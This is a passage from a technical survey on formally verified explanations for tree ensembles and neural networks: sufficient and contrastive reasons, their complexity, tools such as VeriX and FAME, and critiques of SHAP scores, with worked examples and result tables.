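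A solver can compute such ranges by widening each feature's interval to the next threshold and checking whether the guarantee still holds. With several features, widening one range may limit how far another can grow, so the result depends on the order in which they are widened. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) addresses this with a search for the explanation that covers as much of the input space as possible.

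### Explaining confidence

In the iris example, setosa leads by 1.13 at the sample but by only 0.08 in the worst case that the sufficient reason allows. Chagas and colleagues therefore let the user require a minimum score as well as the right class. Their loop frees a feature only if the lowest score over all inputs that match the features still fixed stays above that minimum. Each query becomes an optimisation problem. The result is still minimal, because freeing more features cannot raise the lowest score.

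The table shows average results for 100 samples per dataset that boosted trees assigned to the positive class. For the last column, every covered input had to keep at least 75% of the sample's score. The model converts scores to confidence with a sigmoid function.

| Dataset | Features | Confidence at the sample | Ordinary reason: guaranteed confidence, length | 75% requirement: guaranteed confidence, length |
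|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope signals | 10 | 84% | 59%, 3.5 features | 81%, 5.3 features |
| Incomes | 14 | 87% | 58%, 4.9 features | 84%, 6.7 features |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 99% | 62%, 3.3 features | 99%, 8.0 features |
| Spam | 57 | 92% | 52%, 13.3 features | 89%, 19.1 features |

An ordinary reason for a spam verdict thus covers some e-mails that the model only barely classifies as spam. Chagas and colleagues found a reason with the same number of features but a higher guaranteed confidence for between 1% and 34% of the samples, depending on the dataset and class. The guarantee applies to the model's reported confidence, which may be a poor estimate of how often the model is right.

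### Complexity by model class

How hard it is to find an explanation depends on the model and the kind of explanation. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews most of the results in this table.

| Model | Minimal sufficient reason | Minimum sufficient reason | Smallest contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time | polynomial time |
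| Single decision tree | polynomial time | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Tree ensemble or ReLU network | one hard query per feature | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | NP-hard |

For a linear model, both kinds of explanation can be found by sorting the features by how much each can lower the score. Suppose the score is 5 above the threshold, and moving the three features to their worst values would lower it by 1, 2 and 4 respectively. Freeing the first two lowers the score by at most 3, so the third feature alone is a minimum sufficient reason. A contrastive explanation takes the features with the largest effects first. Changing the third and second together can lower the score by 6, which flips the class.

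*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends this to models that add up one curve per feature. The sorting method still works if each curve's lowest point is easy to find, as it is for smooth cubic curves or for features with few possible values. If each curve is a neural network with a continuous input, finding that point is hard, and so is finding a minimum reason.

In a single tree, each leaf with a different class conflicts with the sample on certain features. A sufficient reason is a set of features that includes at least one conflicting feature for every such leaf. Checking this is easy, but finding the smallest such set is a hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard. Finding the smallest contrastive explanation only requires finding which of these leaves has the fewest conflicts.

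Izza and Marques-Silva prove that even checking whether a set of features is a minimal sufficient reason for a random forest's prediction is Dᴾ-complete. The task combines a coNP problem, proving that the set is sufficient, with an NP problem, finding a counterexample for each feature that could be dropped. Finding a minimum sufficient reason, one with the fewest features, is harder still. Its Σ₂ᵖ-hardness suggests that it would remain hard even if a solver could answer every sufficiency query instantly, because the solver would still have to choose among up to 2^n sets of features.

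Shahaf Bassan, Guy Amir and co-authors found in 2025 that limiting the number of trees in an ensemble makes some explanations easier to compute. Limiting the size of each tree doesn't help, because the 3-SAT formulas in the previous section need only one small tree per clause. Three trees with 64 leaves each have at most 262,144 combinations of leaves, and a program can treat each combination like a leaf of a single tree. For any fixed number of trees, minimal sufficient reasons and smallest contrastive explanations can therefore be computed in polynomial time, although the exponent grows with the number of trees. Finding a minimum sufficient reason remains NP-hard, as it is for one tree.

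The same limit does not help with ensembles of linear models. Suppose an ensemble has three models. The first outputs "yes" if a weighted sum of binary features is at least 1,000, the second outputs "yes" if the same sum is at most 1,000, and the third always outputs "no". The majority vote is "yes" only if the sum is exactly 1,000. Deciding whether any input gives that sum is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete when the weights can be large.

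### Impossible inputs

The definition of a sufficient reason lets the free features take any combination of values, even impossible ones. For example, nobody is both a husband and never married, but a solver without this constraint can use such a person as a counterexample, and the loop then keeps a feature that it could have freed. The resulting reason may be longer than necessary, but it is still correct, because a reason that holds for all inputs also holds for the possible ones. The problem is worse for contrastive explanations, which may describe a change that could never happen.

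The usual reply is to add the known constraints to the query. In the vote of three equal trees, suppose x1 and x2 always have the same value. At (1, 1, 1), fixing x1 now also fixes x2, so {x1} is a sufficient reason, and so is {x2}. The only minimal contrastive explanation is {x1, x2}. The duality still holds, and each minimal sufficient reason now contains one feature instead of two.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) uses background knowledge in this way, including rules extracted from the data. If such a rule holds in the training data but not in general, the explanation is no longer guaranteed for new inputs that break the rule. Constraints can also produce redundant explanations, such as {x1} and {x2} above, which apply to exactly the same inputs. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) studies this problem and the complexity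 of explanations with constraints. Complicated constraints can make the queries hard even for a single tree, because the constraints can encode a 3-SAT formula.

### Explanations too long to read

A reason with 36 of 60 sonar readings is correct, but few people could use it. Finding a minimum reason does not always help. In the vote of 101 trees, every sufficient reason has at least 51 features.

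A probabilistic sufficient reason relaxes the guarantee. The remaining features follow a chosen probability distribution, and the prediction has to stay the same with probability at least δ:

Pr( f(z) = f(v), given that z agrees with v on S ) ≥ δ.

With δ = 1, this is essentially the original definition if every input has nonzero probability. In the vote of three trees at (1, 1, 1), suppose each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Fixing x1 alone preserves "yes" in three of four cases, so {x1} is enough for δ = 0.75. This explanation is half as long, but it depends on the chosen distribution and no longer rules out a counterexample.

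Probabilistic reasons are also harder to compute, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. At (1, 1, 0), "yes" has a probability of 50% with nothing fixed, but only 25% once x3 is fixed at 0. The loop that frees one feature at a time can therefore stop at a set that is not minimal. Freeing two features together might work even when freeing either one alone fails. Bassan and colleagues cite a proof that finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for a single decision tree.

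### Explaining the whole model

The explanations so far are local, meaning each concerns one prediction. A global sufficient reason is a single set of features that suffices to determine the prediction at every input. There is exactly one minimal set of this kind, and it contains every feature that ever affects the prediction, which is often nearly all of them.

Bassan, Huang and Katz show that minimal sets for the probabilistic version are easier to find globally than locally. The global version requires the probability above to be at least δ on average over all inputs. Fixing another feature can never lower this average, so the simple loop always finds a minimal set. In the vote of three trees, for example, fixing x3 raises the average from 50% to 62.5%, although it lowers the probability at (1, 1, 0). If the distribution is a finite dataset, the loop takes polynomial time for any model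 that runs in polynomial time, including tree ensembles and neural networks. The local version remains NP-hard for both.

The global method is fast because it only runs the model on the rows of the dataset and compares rows that agree on the chosen features. The result is guaranteed only for those rows. It can also be trivial if some feature, such as a precise measurement, has a different value in every row. No two rows then agree on that feature, so it counts as a global sufficient reason by itself.

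## Sufficient reasons for neural networks

For a neural network, each step of the loop that frees one feature at a time is a full verification query, so a 784-pixel image needs 784 sequential queries. Under the original definition, a free pixel can take any value from black to white, which makes many neurons unstable. The last queries, with most of the image free, are the hardest. Even at 100 seconds per query, a single explanation would take about 22 hours. Until 2023, exact explanations were therefore limited to networks with a few tens of ReLU neurons.

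### Explanations within a radius

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, let the free features change only slightly. For a sample v and a radius ε, a set S of features is a distance-restricted sufficient reason if

f(x) = f(v) for every input x within distance ε of v that agrees with v on S.

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient within a fixed radius is a local robustness query with those features held fixed, so existing robustness verifiers can answer it. If the verifier times out when testing whether a feature can be freed, the result counts as "unknown" and the feature stays fixed. The duality between sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations also holds within a fixed radius.

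An example adapted from theirs shows how much the radius matters. A model outputs class 1 if x1 lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 ≥ x2 + x3. The sample (1, 1, 1) belongs to class 1, and each free feature can move by up to the radius ε.

| Radius ε | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | the empty set |
| 0.5 | {x1} and {x2, x3} |
| 1 | {x1} |
| 1.5 | {x1, x2} and {x1, x3} |
| no limit | {x1, x2, x3} |

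Within radius 1, fixing x1 is enough to guarantee the prediction. But the input (1, 3, 3) has the same x1 and belongs to class 0, so the guarantee doesn't extend to inputs further away. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes this as giving up global validity for a local definition that robustness tools can handle.

Another limitation, shown in the first row, is that if the model is robust within the radius, the empty set is sufficient and there is nothing to explain. The radius therefore has to be large enough for the prediction to change, which makes the queries harder than many robustness proofs.

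Huang and Marques-Silva tested the idea on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using the verifier Marabou. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, more than ten times as many as the networks that earlier methods could explain. The test showed that the method could handle more neurons, but it did not show whether the method could handle more features, because these networks have only five inputs and each explanation took five queries.

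### Choosing the order of the queries

Images have far more features. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) explains image classifiers with the same loop but frees the least influential pixels first. Each freed pixel reduces the margin that protects the prediction, so this order lets VeriX free more pixels. It estimates a pixel's influence by setting the pixel to zero or inverting it and measuring how the predicted class's score changes.

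For handwritten digits at a radius of 5% of the pixel range, the average reason had 181 pixels with this order and 294 with a random one. When Wu and colleagues replaced the complete verifier with bound propagation alone, the average reason grew from 181 to 331 pixels, although the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds.

VeriX+, by Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, makes three changes:

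- To choose the order, it lets each pixel vary alone within the radius and computes a lower bound on the predicted class's score. Pixels with the highest bounds come first.
- It tries to free half of the remaining pixels in one query. If that fails, it splits the half again, as in a binary search. With 16 features of which only the sixth has to stay, this takes 10 queries instead of 16.
- Within each query, it checks the most likely rival classes first, because one successful rival is enough to end the query.

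The binary search returns the same set as the one-by-one loop, but it needs about 50% more queries if almost every feature has to stay. The table gives average results for three convolutional networks, at a radius of 5% for digits and 1% for the others.

| Images | VeriX | VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 106 pixels, 439 s | 101 pixels, 42 s |
| Traffic signs | 569 pixels, 1,898 s | 356 pixels, 251 s |
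| CIFAR-10 | 665 pixels, 1,617 s | 554 pixels, 371 s |

The new order accounts for all of the reduction in size, while binary search saved most of the time.

### Explaining a smaller network first

Queries can also be run on a smaller network to reduce computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) builds one by merging neurons that behave alike on the input set into a single neuron. For each class, the smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output. Any sufficient reason for the smaller network is therefore also sufficient for the original.

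Their example has three features and three hidden neurons. With features 2 and 3 fixed, the hidden neurons range over 3–5, 3–5 and 6–7, and the merged neuron over 3–7. The output ranges widen, but class 2 still wins:

| Fixed features | Network | Class 1 | Class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | original | 15–22 | 46–55 |
| 2 and 3 | all three neurons merged | 12–28 | 31–59 |
| 3 only | all three neurons merged | 4–28 | 17–59 |
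| 3 only | first two neurons merged | 8–22 | 37–55 |

In the third row the ranges overlap, so the small network cannot be used to prove that feature 3 is sufficient. The method then looks for a counterexample and runs it through the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay; otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. In the last row, a slightly larger network is enough to prove that feature 3 is sufficient by itself.

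This reduced the average time per explanation by 41% for digits, 36% for CIFAR-10 and 56% for traffic signs, though traffic signs still took 2.8 hours, down from 6.5. The method also processed more features within a fixed time limit, which made the reasons shorter. After 100 seconds, the reasons for digits contained 204 pixels instead of 409. These results compare the method only with the one-by-one loop, so they do not show how much it would improve VeriX+'s binary search.

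Bassan and colleagues also checked the explanations from two methods that rely on sampling. Anchor's explanations were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 3% of the CIFAR-10 images and 17% of the traffic signs. SIS, which also searches for sufficient subsets, did worse on all three.

### Freeing features in batches

VeriX+ still depends on a good feature order, and choosing one requires some idea of which features matter, which is what the explanation is meant to show. FAME, which Boumazouza and colleagues published in March 2026, frees most of the features without an order because it processes them all at once.

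If freeing one feature produces a counterexample, freeing others as well cannot remove it, so that feature has to stay fixed. Searches for such features can therefore run in parallel. Features that can each be freed alone may not be safe to free together, so FAME uses a batch certificate built from CROWN's linear bounds to free several at once.

For each rival class i, CROWN provides a linear function that is never below the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. Let bᵢ be the value of this function at the sample, and let cᵢⱼ be the most that feature j can add to it within the radius. FAME can free a set A of features if

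max over i of ( bᵢ + sum of cᵢⱼ over j in A ) ≤ 0.

Suppose there is one rival, with b = −1.0, and four features can add 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6.

- Freeing any one feature gives at most −1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4, so each is safe alone.
- Freeing the first three gives −1.0 + 0.9 = −0.1, so they are safe together.
- Freeing all four gives −1.0 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the certificate fails.

FAME frees the first three features and keeps the fourth. The sum accounts for interactions between features because the linear function is valid for every combination of permitted changes. The failure in the last line does not prove that the prediction can change, since the bound may be loose.

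With one rival, FAME can find the largest batch by adding features in order of their contributions. With several rivals, each has its own limit, and finding the largest batch is NP-hard. FAME therefore works greedily, next freeing the feature whose largest share of any limit is smallest. Suppose the limits are 10 and 20, and three features use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3). Their largest shares are 40%, 70% and 30%, so FAME frees the third feature and then the first. It doesn't free the second, because that would bring the total for the first limit to 12. In tests, one round of this rule kept at most about nine more features on average than an exact solver, in about a tenth of the time.

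CROWN's bounds are loose when every feature can vary. FAME tightens them by assuming that at most m features change in addition to those already free, and it then frees no more than m in that round. It tries different values of m, frees the largest batch it finds, recomputes the bounds and repeats. Finally, it tests the remaining features with CROWN alone. The result is sufficient, and CROWN can't certify freeing any more features, but a smaller subset may still be sufficient. An optional second stage uses attacks to find features that must stay and runs VeriX+ on the rest, which makes the reason minimal.

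The table shows the average number of features kept and the time taken. The middle column has no proof of true minimality.

| Network | VeriX+ | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 13.9 s | 225 in 8.8 s | 224 in 13.7 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 56.7 s | 122 in 5.6 s | 114 in 33.8 s |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 in 56.2 s | 333 in 5.3 s | 333 in 9.3 s |
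| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7.4 s | 322 in 138 s |

On the convolutional traffic-sign network, FAME was 25 times as fast as VeriX+ and kept slightly fewer features. Proving that its reasons were minimal raised the time to 138 seconds, so with the same guarantee it took only about a quarter less time than VeriX+. On the fully connected traffic-sign network, FAME was faster but its reasons were longer. Oddly, a single round on that network kept only 243 features, although further rounds should only free more. Boumazouza and colleagues do not explain this.

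FAME's advantage in size is also uncertain for digits. Wu and colleagues, in their own tests at the same radius, report averages of 180 and 101 pixels for VeriX+ on the two digit networks, compared with 280 and 160 in the table. Their averages are also lower than FAME's, though the two teams may have averaged over different images. The speed gains are more convincing, because FAME by itself was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks.

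Boumazouza and colleagues also estimate how far FAME's reasons are from minimal, reporting an average distance of 44 features for the first digit network and 104 for the second. These figures seem to count the features that the attacks left undecided, which would be the most that an exact method could still remove. The actual difference was much smaller, since VeriX+ removed fewer than nine features on average from the reasons for each of the four networks.

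These experiments ran on laptop-class hardware, an Apple M2 Pro with 16 GB of memory, but the networks were small. The two fully connected networks had 20 hidden neurons each, about as many as those Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2018. Much of the progress since then has come from limiting the radius.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tested a larger network, ResNet-2B, on an Nvidia A100 GPU. It has five convolutional layers and classifies CIFAR-10 images of 1,024 pixels. At a radius of 2/255, VeriX+ consistently ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed between five and six pixels on average, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. However, the paper reports an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full procedure, and again doesn't explain why. The reasons therefore contain between about 550 and 780 of the 1,024 pixels.

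### What hundreds of pixels tell a reader

A set of 322 pixels can be informative as a picture, though it is too long to read as a list of conditions. VeriX's reasons for handwritten digits include many background pixels. To classify an image as a 2, the network has to rule out a 0 and a 3, so some pixels on the left and in the middle must stay dark. A method that highlights only the pen strokes would miss these pixels. VeriX also provides a counterexample for most of the pixels it keeps, which shows the user what the network would otherwise have predicted.

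Wu and colleagues also explained a network that estimates how far a taxiing aircraft is from the centreline. The reasons followed the painted lines but also included empty ground at the bottom of the picture, probably because the network uses the absence of a line there as evidence.

Such pictures need careful reading because they depend on the order in which VeriX checks pixels and on the radius. Wu and colleagues found that VeriX's order produced more sensible explanations than a random order, but both kinds of explanation have the same guarantee, so part of what makes the picture convincing comes from the ordering heuristic and not from the proof. For one image of a 0, a radius of 5% gave a recognisable outline, while at 1% every pixel was irrelevant.

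The size of a sufficient reason may be more useful than its contents. Wu and colleagues found that the reasons for a digit classifier's predictions averaged 177 pixels when the prediction was correct and 399 when it was wrong. Size also distinguished digits from unfamiliar images better than the network's own confidence did, scoring 93% for CIFAR-10 pictures and 98% for traffic signs, where 50% is chance. For detecting wrong predictions, size was only about as good as confidence, which takes no extra time to compute.

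Wu and colleagues leave the question of whether such explanations help people for future work. Bassan and colleagues cite studies in which people predicted a model's behaviour better with sufficient conditions than with importance scores.

### Concepts instead of pixels

A reason such as "there is a harbour in the picture" would be much easier to use. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) compute such reasons in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They split a classifier into an encoder, which turns the image into a vector, and a head, which turns the vector into a class. They then look for directions in the vector space that correspond to words such as "harbour" or "forest".

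The directions come from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP's text encoder turns captions about a concept into a vector, and a linear map connects CLIP's vectors with those of the classifier. Erasing a concept means changing the image's vector so that it has no component along the concept's direction. A set of concepts is a sufficient reason if erasing any combination of the other concepts leaves the class unchanged.

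With a vocabulary of ten concepts, checking whether one of them is sufficient would require trying all 2^9 = 512 ways to erase the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming monotonicity, which means that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. If the predicted class stays the same when all nine other concepts are erased, it also stays the same when only some of them are, so one run of the head is enough.

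They applied the method to CLIP itself and to the image classifiers ResNet18 and VGG19, which are far larger than the networks FAME can explain. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone was a sufficient reason for the model's prediction. A few short reasons covered most of the images in a group. Such reasons can reveal when a model relies on the background instead of the object.

However, the guarantee is much weaker than the one for pixels. It covers a finite set of edited vectors, not a region of possible images, and it depends on the monotonicity assumption, which has experimental support but no proof. Erasing one concept can also change the strength of others, and the CLIP direction for "harbour" may not match what the classifier has learned.

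### Networks built to be explained

Another approach is to choose an architecture that makes exact explanations easier to compute. A neural additive model's score is a constant plus one term per feature, and a separate small network computes each term. Once a verifier has bounded each term, the sorting method for linear models finds a minimum sufficient reason.

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) presents an algorithm that finds a minimum reason for these models with only a logarithmic number of parallel queries, whereas a general network can require exponentially many. Each query concerns a network with a single input. These queries are still hard in the worst case, but such networks are usually small.

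Additive models lose accuracy because they cannot represent interactions between features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) allows terms that depend on several features. It proves that finding a minimum sufficient reason then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-hard, as for general networks, even if each term uses at most a fixed number of features.

Their main remedy is a stricter definition. In a strongly sufficient reason, each term can choose its own values for the free features, even if the choices contradict each other. Suppose the score is f(x1, x2) + g(x2, x3), the sample is (1, 0, 1), and only x2 is free:

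| x2 | f | g | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The score is always positive, so {x1, x3} is a sufficient reason. It is not strongly sufficient, because setting x2 = 0 in f and x2 = 1 in g gives a total of −4. The stricter definition can therefore make explanations longer, but any strongly sufficient reason is also sufficient in the ordinary sense.

In return, the terms become independent. For each choice of free features within a term, a verifier bounds how much that term can lower the score. A mixed-integer solver then finds the smallest set of fixed features for which the total drop does not exceed the margin. In the example, f cannot fall below its value at the sample, but g can fall by 5, which exceeds the margin of 1. If the terms share few features, a second algorithm finds minimum reasons under the ordinary definition.

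On nine benchmarks, Refaeli and colleagues obtained much smaller explanations than the one-by-one loop did, often in less time. Their models were also considerably more accurate than purely additive ones. However, the terms have to stay small, because the number of possible sets of free features doubles with each added feature, from eight for a term with three features to over a million for one with 20. The method also requires training a model of this form from the start, so it cannot explain a conventional network already in use.

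## Feature attributions with guarantees

Feature attribution gives each feature a number, whereas a sufficient reason lists features without ranking them. SHAP, the best-known attribution method, uses game theory to define these numbers. For neural networks, SHAP tools usually only estimate them. A verifier can now prove bounds on the numbers, but some researchers argue that even the exact numbers can mislead.

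### What SHAP computes

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, treats the features as the members and the model's output as the winnings. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in S keep their values from the sample and the others vary at random, usually by taking values from a background set of real inputs. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

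φᵢ = sum over all S without i of [ |S|!·(n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random ordering. The score is therefore the average change in v, over all orderings, when feature i takes its sample value.

In the vote of three equal trees at (1, 1, 0), the output is 1 for "yes" and each free feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Fixing x3 at 0 first lowers the average output from 1/2 to 1/4. Fixing it second lowers the average from 3/4 to 1/2. Fixing it last changes nothing, because the other two votes have already decided the result. The score of x3 is the average of these three changes, −1/6. By the same method, x1 and x2 score 1/3 each. The scores always add up to the output at the sample minus the average output, which here is 1 − 1/2.

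### Why trees are easier than networks

The formula has 2^(n−1) terms per feature, but SHAP values for a tree ensemble can be computed without evaluating each term separately if the features vary independently and SHAP explains the ensemble's total score. The average total score is the sum of the trees' average scores, so each tree can be handled separately, and incompatible leaves in different trees, the main obstacle in verification, cause no difficulty. Within a tree, each leaf contributes its value times the probability of reaching it. That probability is a product with one factor per feature, so the terms for all feature sets of the same size can be added up together in polynomial time.

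This shortcut fails when SHAP explains the predicted class, because the class depends on all the trees at once. Bassan and colleagues found the same difference for additive models whose features have few possible values. Computing exact SHAP values takes polynomial time for the numeric score but is #P-complete for the class, which means it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

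Exact SHAP scores are hard to compute for neural networks for a similar reason. In the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, passing the output y1 through one more ReLU gives 1 for every assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other. The average output over random assignments is then the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. Since the SHAP scores for an input add up to its output minus this average, computing them exactly would make it possible to count the satisfying assignments.

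### Proving bounds on SHAP scores

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses branch and bound to avoid enumerating every set of features. Its algorithm, VeriSHAP, groups the sets into branches. In each branch, some features are fixed at their sample values, others are fixed at background values, and the rest are undecided. Each undecided feature gets a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the network receives m times the sample value plus (1 − m) times the background value. Bound propagation then computes limits on how much a given feature i can change the output anywhere in the branch.

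If a branch has decided s features and r of them have their sample values, its sets have a total weight of

Λ = 1 / ( (s + 1) · (s choose r) ).

Multiplying each branch's limits by its weight and adding up the results gives guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the score.

In the running example network, let the sample be (0.2, 1) and the only background input be (0, 0). Changing x1 from 0 to 0.2 raises y by 0.4 if x2 = 0 and by 0.2 if x2 = 1. Before any split, linear relaxation proves that this increase, and therefore the score of x1, is between 0.2 and 0.4. Splitting on x2 produces two branches, each with weight 1/2, where the increases are exactly 0.4 and 0.2, so the score is 0.3.

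When there are many features, VeriSHAP can close a branch containing millions of feature sets as soon as the branch's lower and upper limits meet. This saves no work when there are only two features. For a linear model, the limits meet before the first split.

The table gives median times over ten samples per dataset, with 100 background inputs and a 600-second time limit. "Within 10%" means the proved range for every score extends at most 10% of the network's output on either side of the range's midpoint.

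| Dataset | Features | Hidden neurons | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 16 | 64 | 18 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 8 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | 192 | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | 64 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel faults | 27 | 16 | 37 s | 322 s | – |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 64 | 49 s | 322 s | – |
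| Annealing | 38 | 64 | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | 64 | 13 s | – | – |

The standard exact method, which goes through all the sets, was faster on the first two datasets, at 4 and 9 seconds, but ran out of GPU memory on all the others.

A 10% range can be too wide to be useful when there are many features. If 60 features contributed equally to the output, each would score less than 2% of it, so the bounds might not show whether a typical score is positive or negative. In a separate test on one sonar sample, VeriSHAP narrowed the range to about 1.1% on either side within 400 seconds.

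The difficulty does not depend only on the number of features and neurons. VeriSHAP failed to get useful bounds on three other datasets, including one on lung cancer whose network has only eight hidden neurons. On the mushroom data, however, it computed exact scores for networks with up to 32,768 hidden neurons, and the time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters. Replacing the ReLUs in the eight-neuron mushroom network with tanh, a smooth function, raised the time for exact scores from 25 to 670 seconds. The width of the initial bounds can help predict the difficulty, because it correlates strongly with the number of branches needed for 10% bounds.

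For one image of a handwritten digit, divided into 64 patches, VeriSHAP computed the exact scores in 34 seconds, although there are 2^64 sets of patches. The background was an all-zero image. The output was constant across many of the sets, probably because much of a digit image is already black and replacing those patches changes nothing.

Sampling is still faster when a rough answer is enough, but a single run does not show how large its error is. Boetius and colleagues therefore also use the exact scores to test the accuracy of sampling estimators. Among recent methods, LeverageSHAP was more accurate than the popular KernelSHAP, while TreeMSR's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

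### A zero score for a feature that matters

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that even exact SHAP scores can be misleading, in which case better computation cannot help. It calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. It shows that SHAP can give irrelevant features more importance than relevant ones.

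One example in their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), has both faults at once. The model has four binary features:

- If x3 = 0, the output is 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1.
- If x3 = 1, the output equals x1 when x4 = 0, and x2 when x4 = 1.

At the sample (0, 0, 1, 1), the output is 0. The minimal sufficient reasons are {x1, x2} and {x2, x4}, so x4 is relevant and x3 is not. The table gives v(S), the average output when the features in S are fixed, for all 16 sets S.

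| Fixed from x1 and x2 | Neither x3 nor x4 fixed | x3 fixed | x4 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 3/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| x1 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x2 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score of x4 comes from comparing the first column of values with the third and the second with the fourth. Fixing x4 raises the average by 1/8 if only x1 is already fixed and lowers it by 1/8 if only x2 is. If x3 is also fixed, the changes are +1/4 and −1/4. All other changes are 0. Sets of equal size have equal weight, so the changes cancel and x4 scores 0.

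For x3, the weights are 1/4 for the empty set and 1/12 for sets of one or two features. The score is

(1/4)(1/8) + (1/12)(1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8) + (1/12)(1/4) = 1/12.

The other two scores are −1/8 for x1 and −1/3 for x2. SHAP thus gives 0 to a relevant feature and a nonzero score to an irrelevant one.

In another of their examples, an irrelevant feature has the largest score. The output is 1 only if x4 = 1 and exactly one of the other three features is 0. At (1, 1, 1, 1) the output is 0, and the only minimal sufficient reason is {x1, x2, x3}, so x4 is irrelevant. But x4 scores 0.17, while the other three features each score −0.12.

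Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such functions exist for arbitrarily large numbers of features. The proofs do not show how often trained models behave this way.

### Whether importance means relevance

The charge depends on the premise that an important feature must belong to some minimal sufficient reason. Huang and Marques-Silva defend this premise by appealing to simplicity. If a sufficient reason includes an irrelevant feature, some smaller set without that feature is also sufficient, so an explanation need not mention the feature.

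Critics reply that SHAP and relevance may measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), another report in the same series, acknowledges this but argues that the scores would still mislead people. It cites an influential justification of Shapley values, under which a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

The disagreement is partly about what "influence" means. Shapley's rule guarantees a score of 0 only to a feature that never changes v, whatever else is fixed. In the four-feature model, x3 changes v: the output at (0, 1, 1, 1), for example, is 1, but setting x3 to 0 makes it 0. SHAP counts such effects at inputs far from the sample, whereas relevance depends only on what is needed to guarantee or change the sample's prediction.

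The critics' case is easier to see in the vote at (1, 1, 0). The only minimal sufficient reason there is {x1, x2}, so x3 is irrelevant, but its score of −1/6 correctly reflects the third tree's vote against the result. The zero for x4 in the four-feature model is harder to defend. Its opposite effects cancel, so a user who took the zero to mean "no influence" would be wrong on either definition.

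Some objections to SHAP don't rely on sufficient reasons. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic problem doesn't match what people use the scores for, and advises against using them except in narrow settings where their meaning is clear.

### Scores based on sufficient reasons

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the characteristic function v. The new v(S) equals 1 if the set of features S is a sufficient reason for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

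They illustrate the change with a model that has two binary features and a numeric output. The output is 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it is 1.5 when x2 = 1 and −0.5 when x2 = 0. At (1, 1), changing x2 alone doesn't affect the output, while changing x1 moves it by at least 0.5, whether or not x2 also changes. Yet the SHAP scores are 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. If any change above, for example, 0.25 counts as a different output, {x1} is the only minimal sufficient reason, and the repaired scores are 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

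These scores agree with relevance by construction, so their agreement gives no reason to accept that scores should agree with relevance in the first place. They are also harder to compute than ordinary SHAP scores. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing them is NP-hard even for a class of logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time.

A repair that needs less computation keeps the SHAP software but replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction matches the one for the input being explained, and 0 otherwise. In tests on six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the modified version never did. But the repair doesn't correct the scores for models with only two classes. In the four-feature model, it only reverses their signs, so x4 still gets 0.

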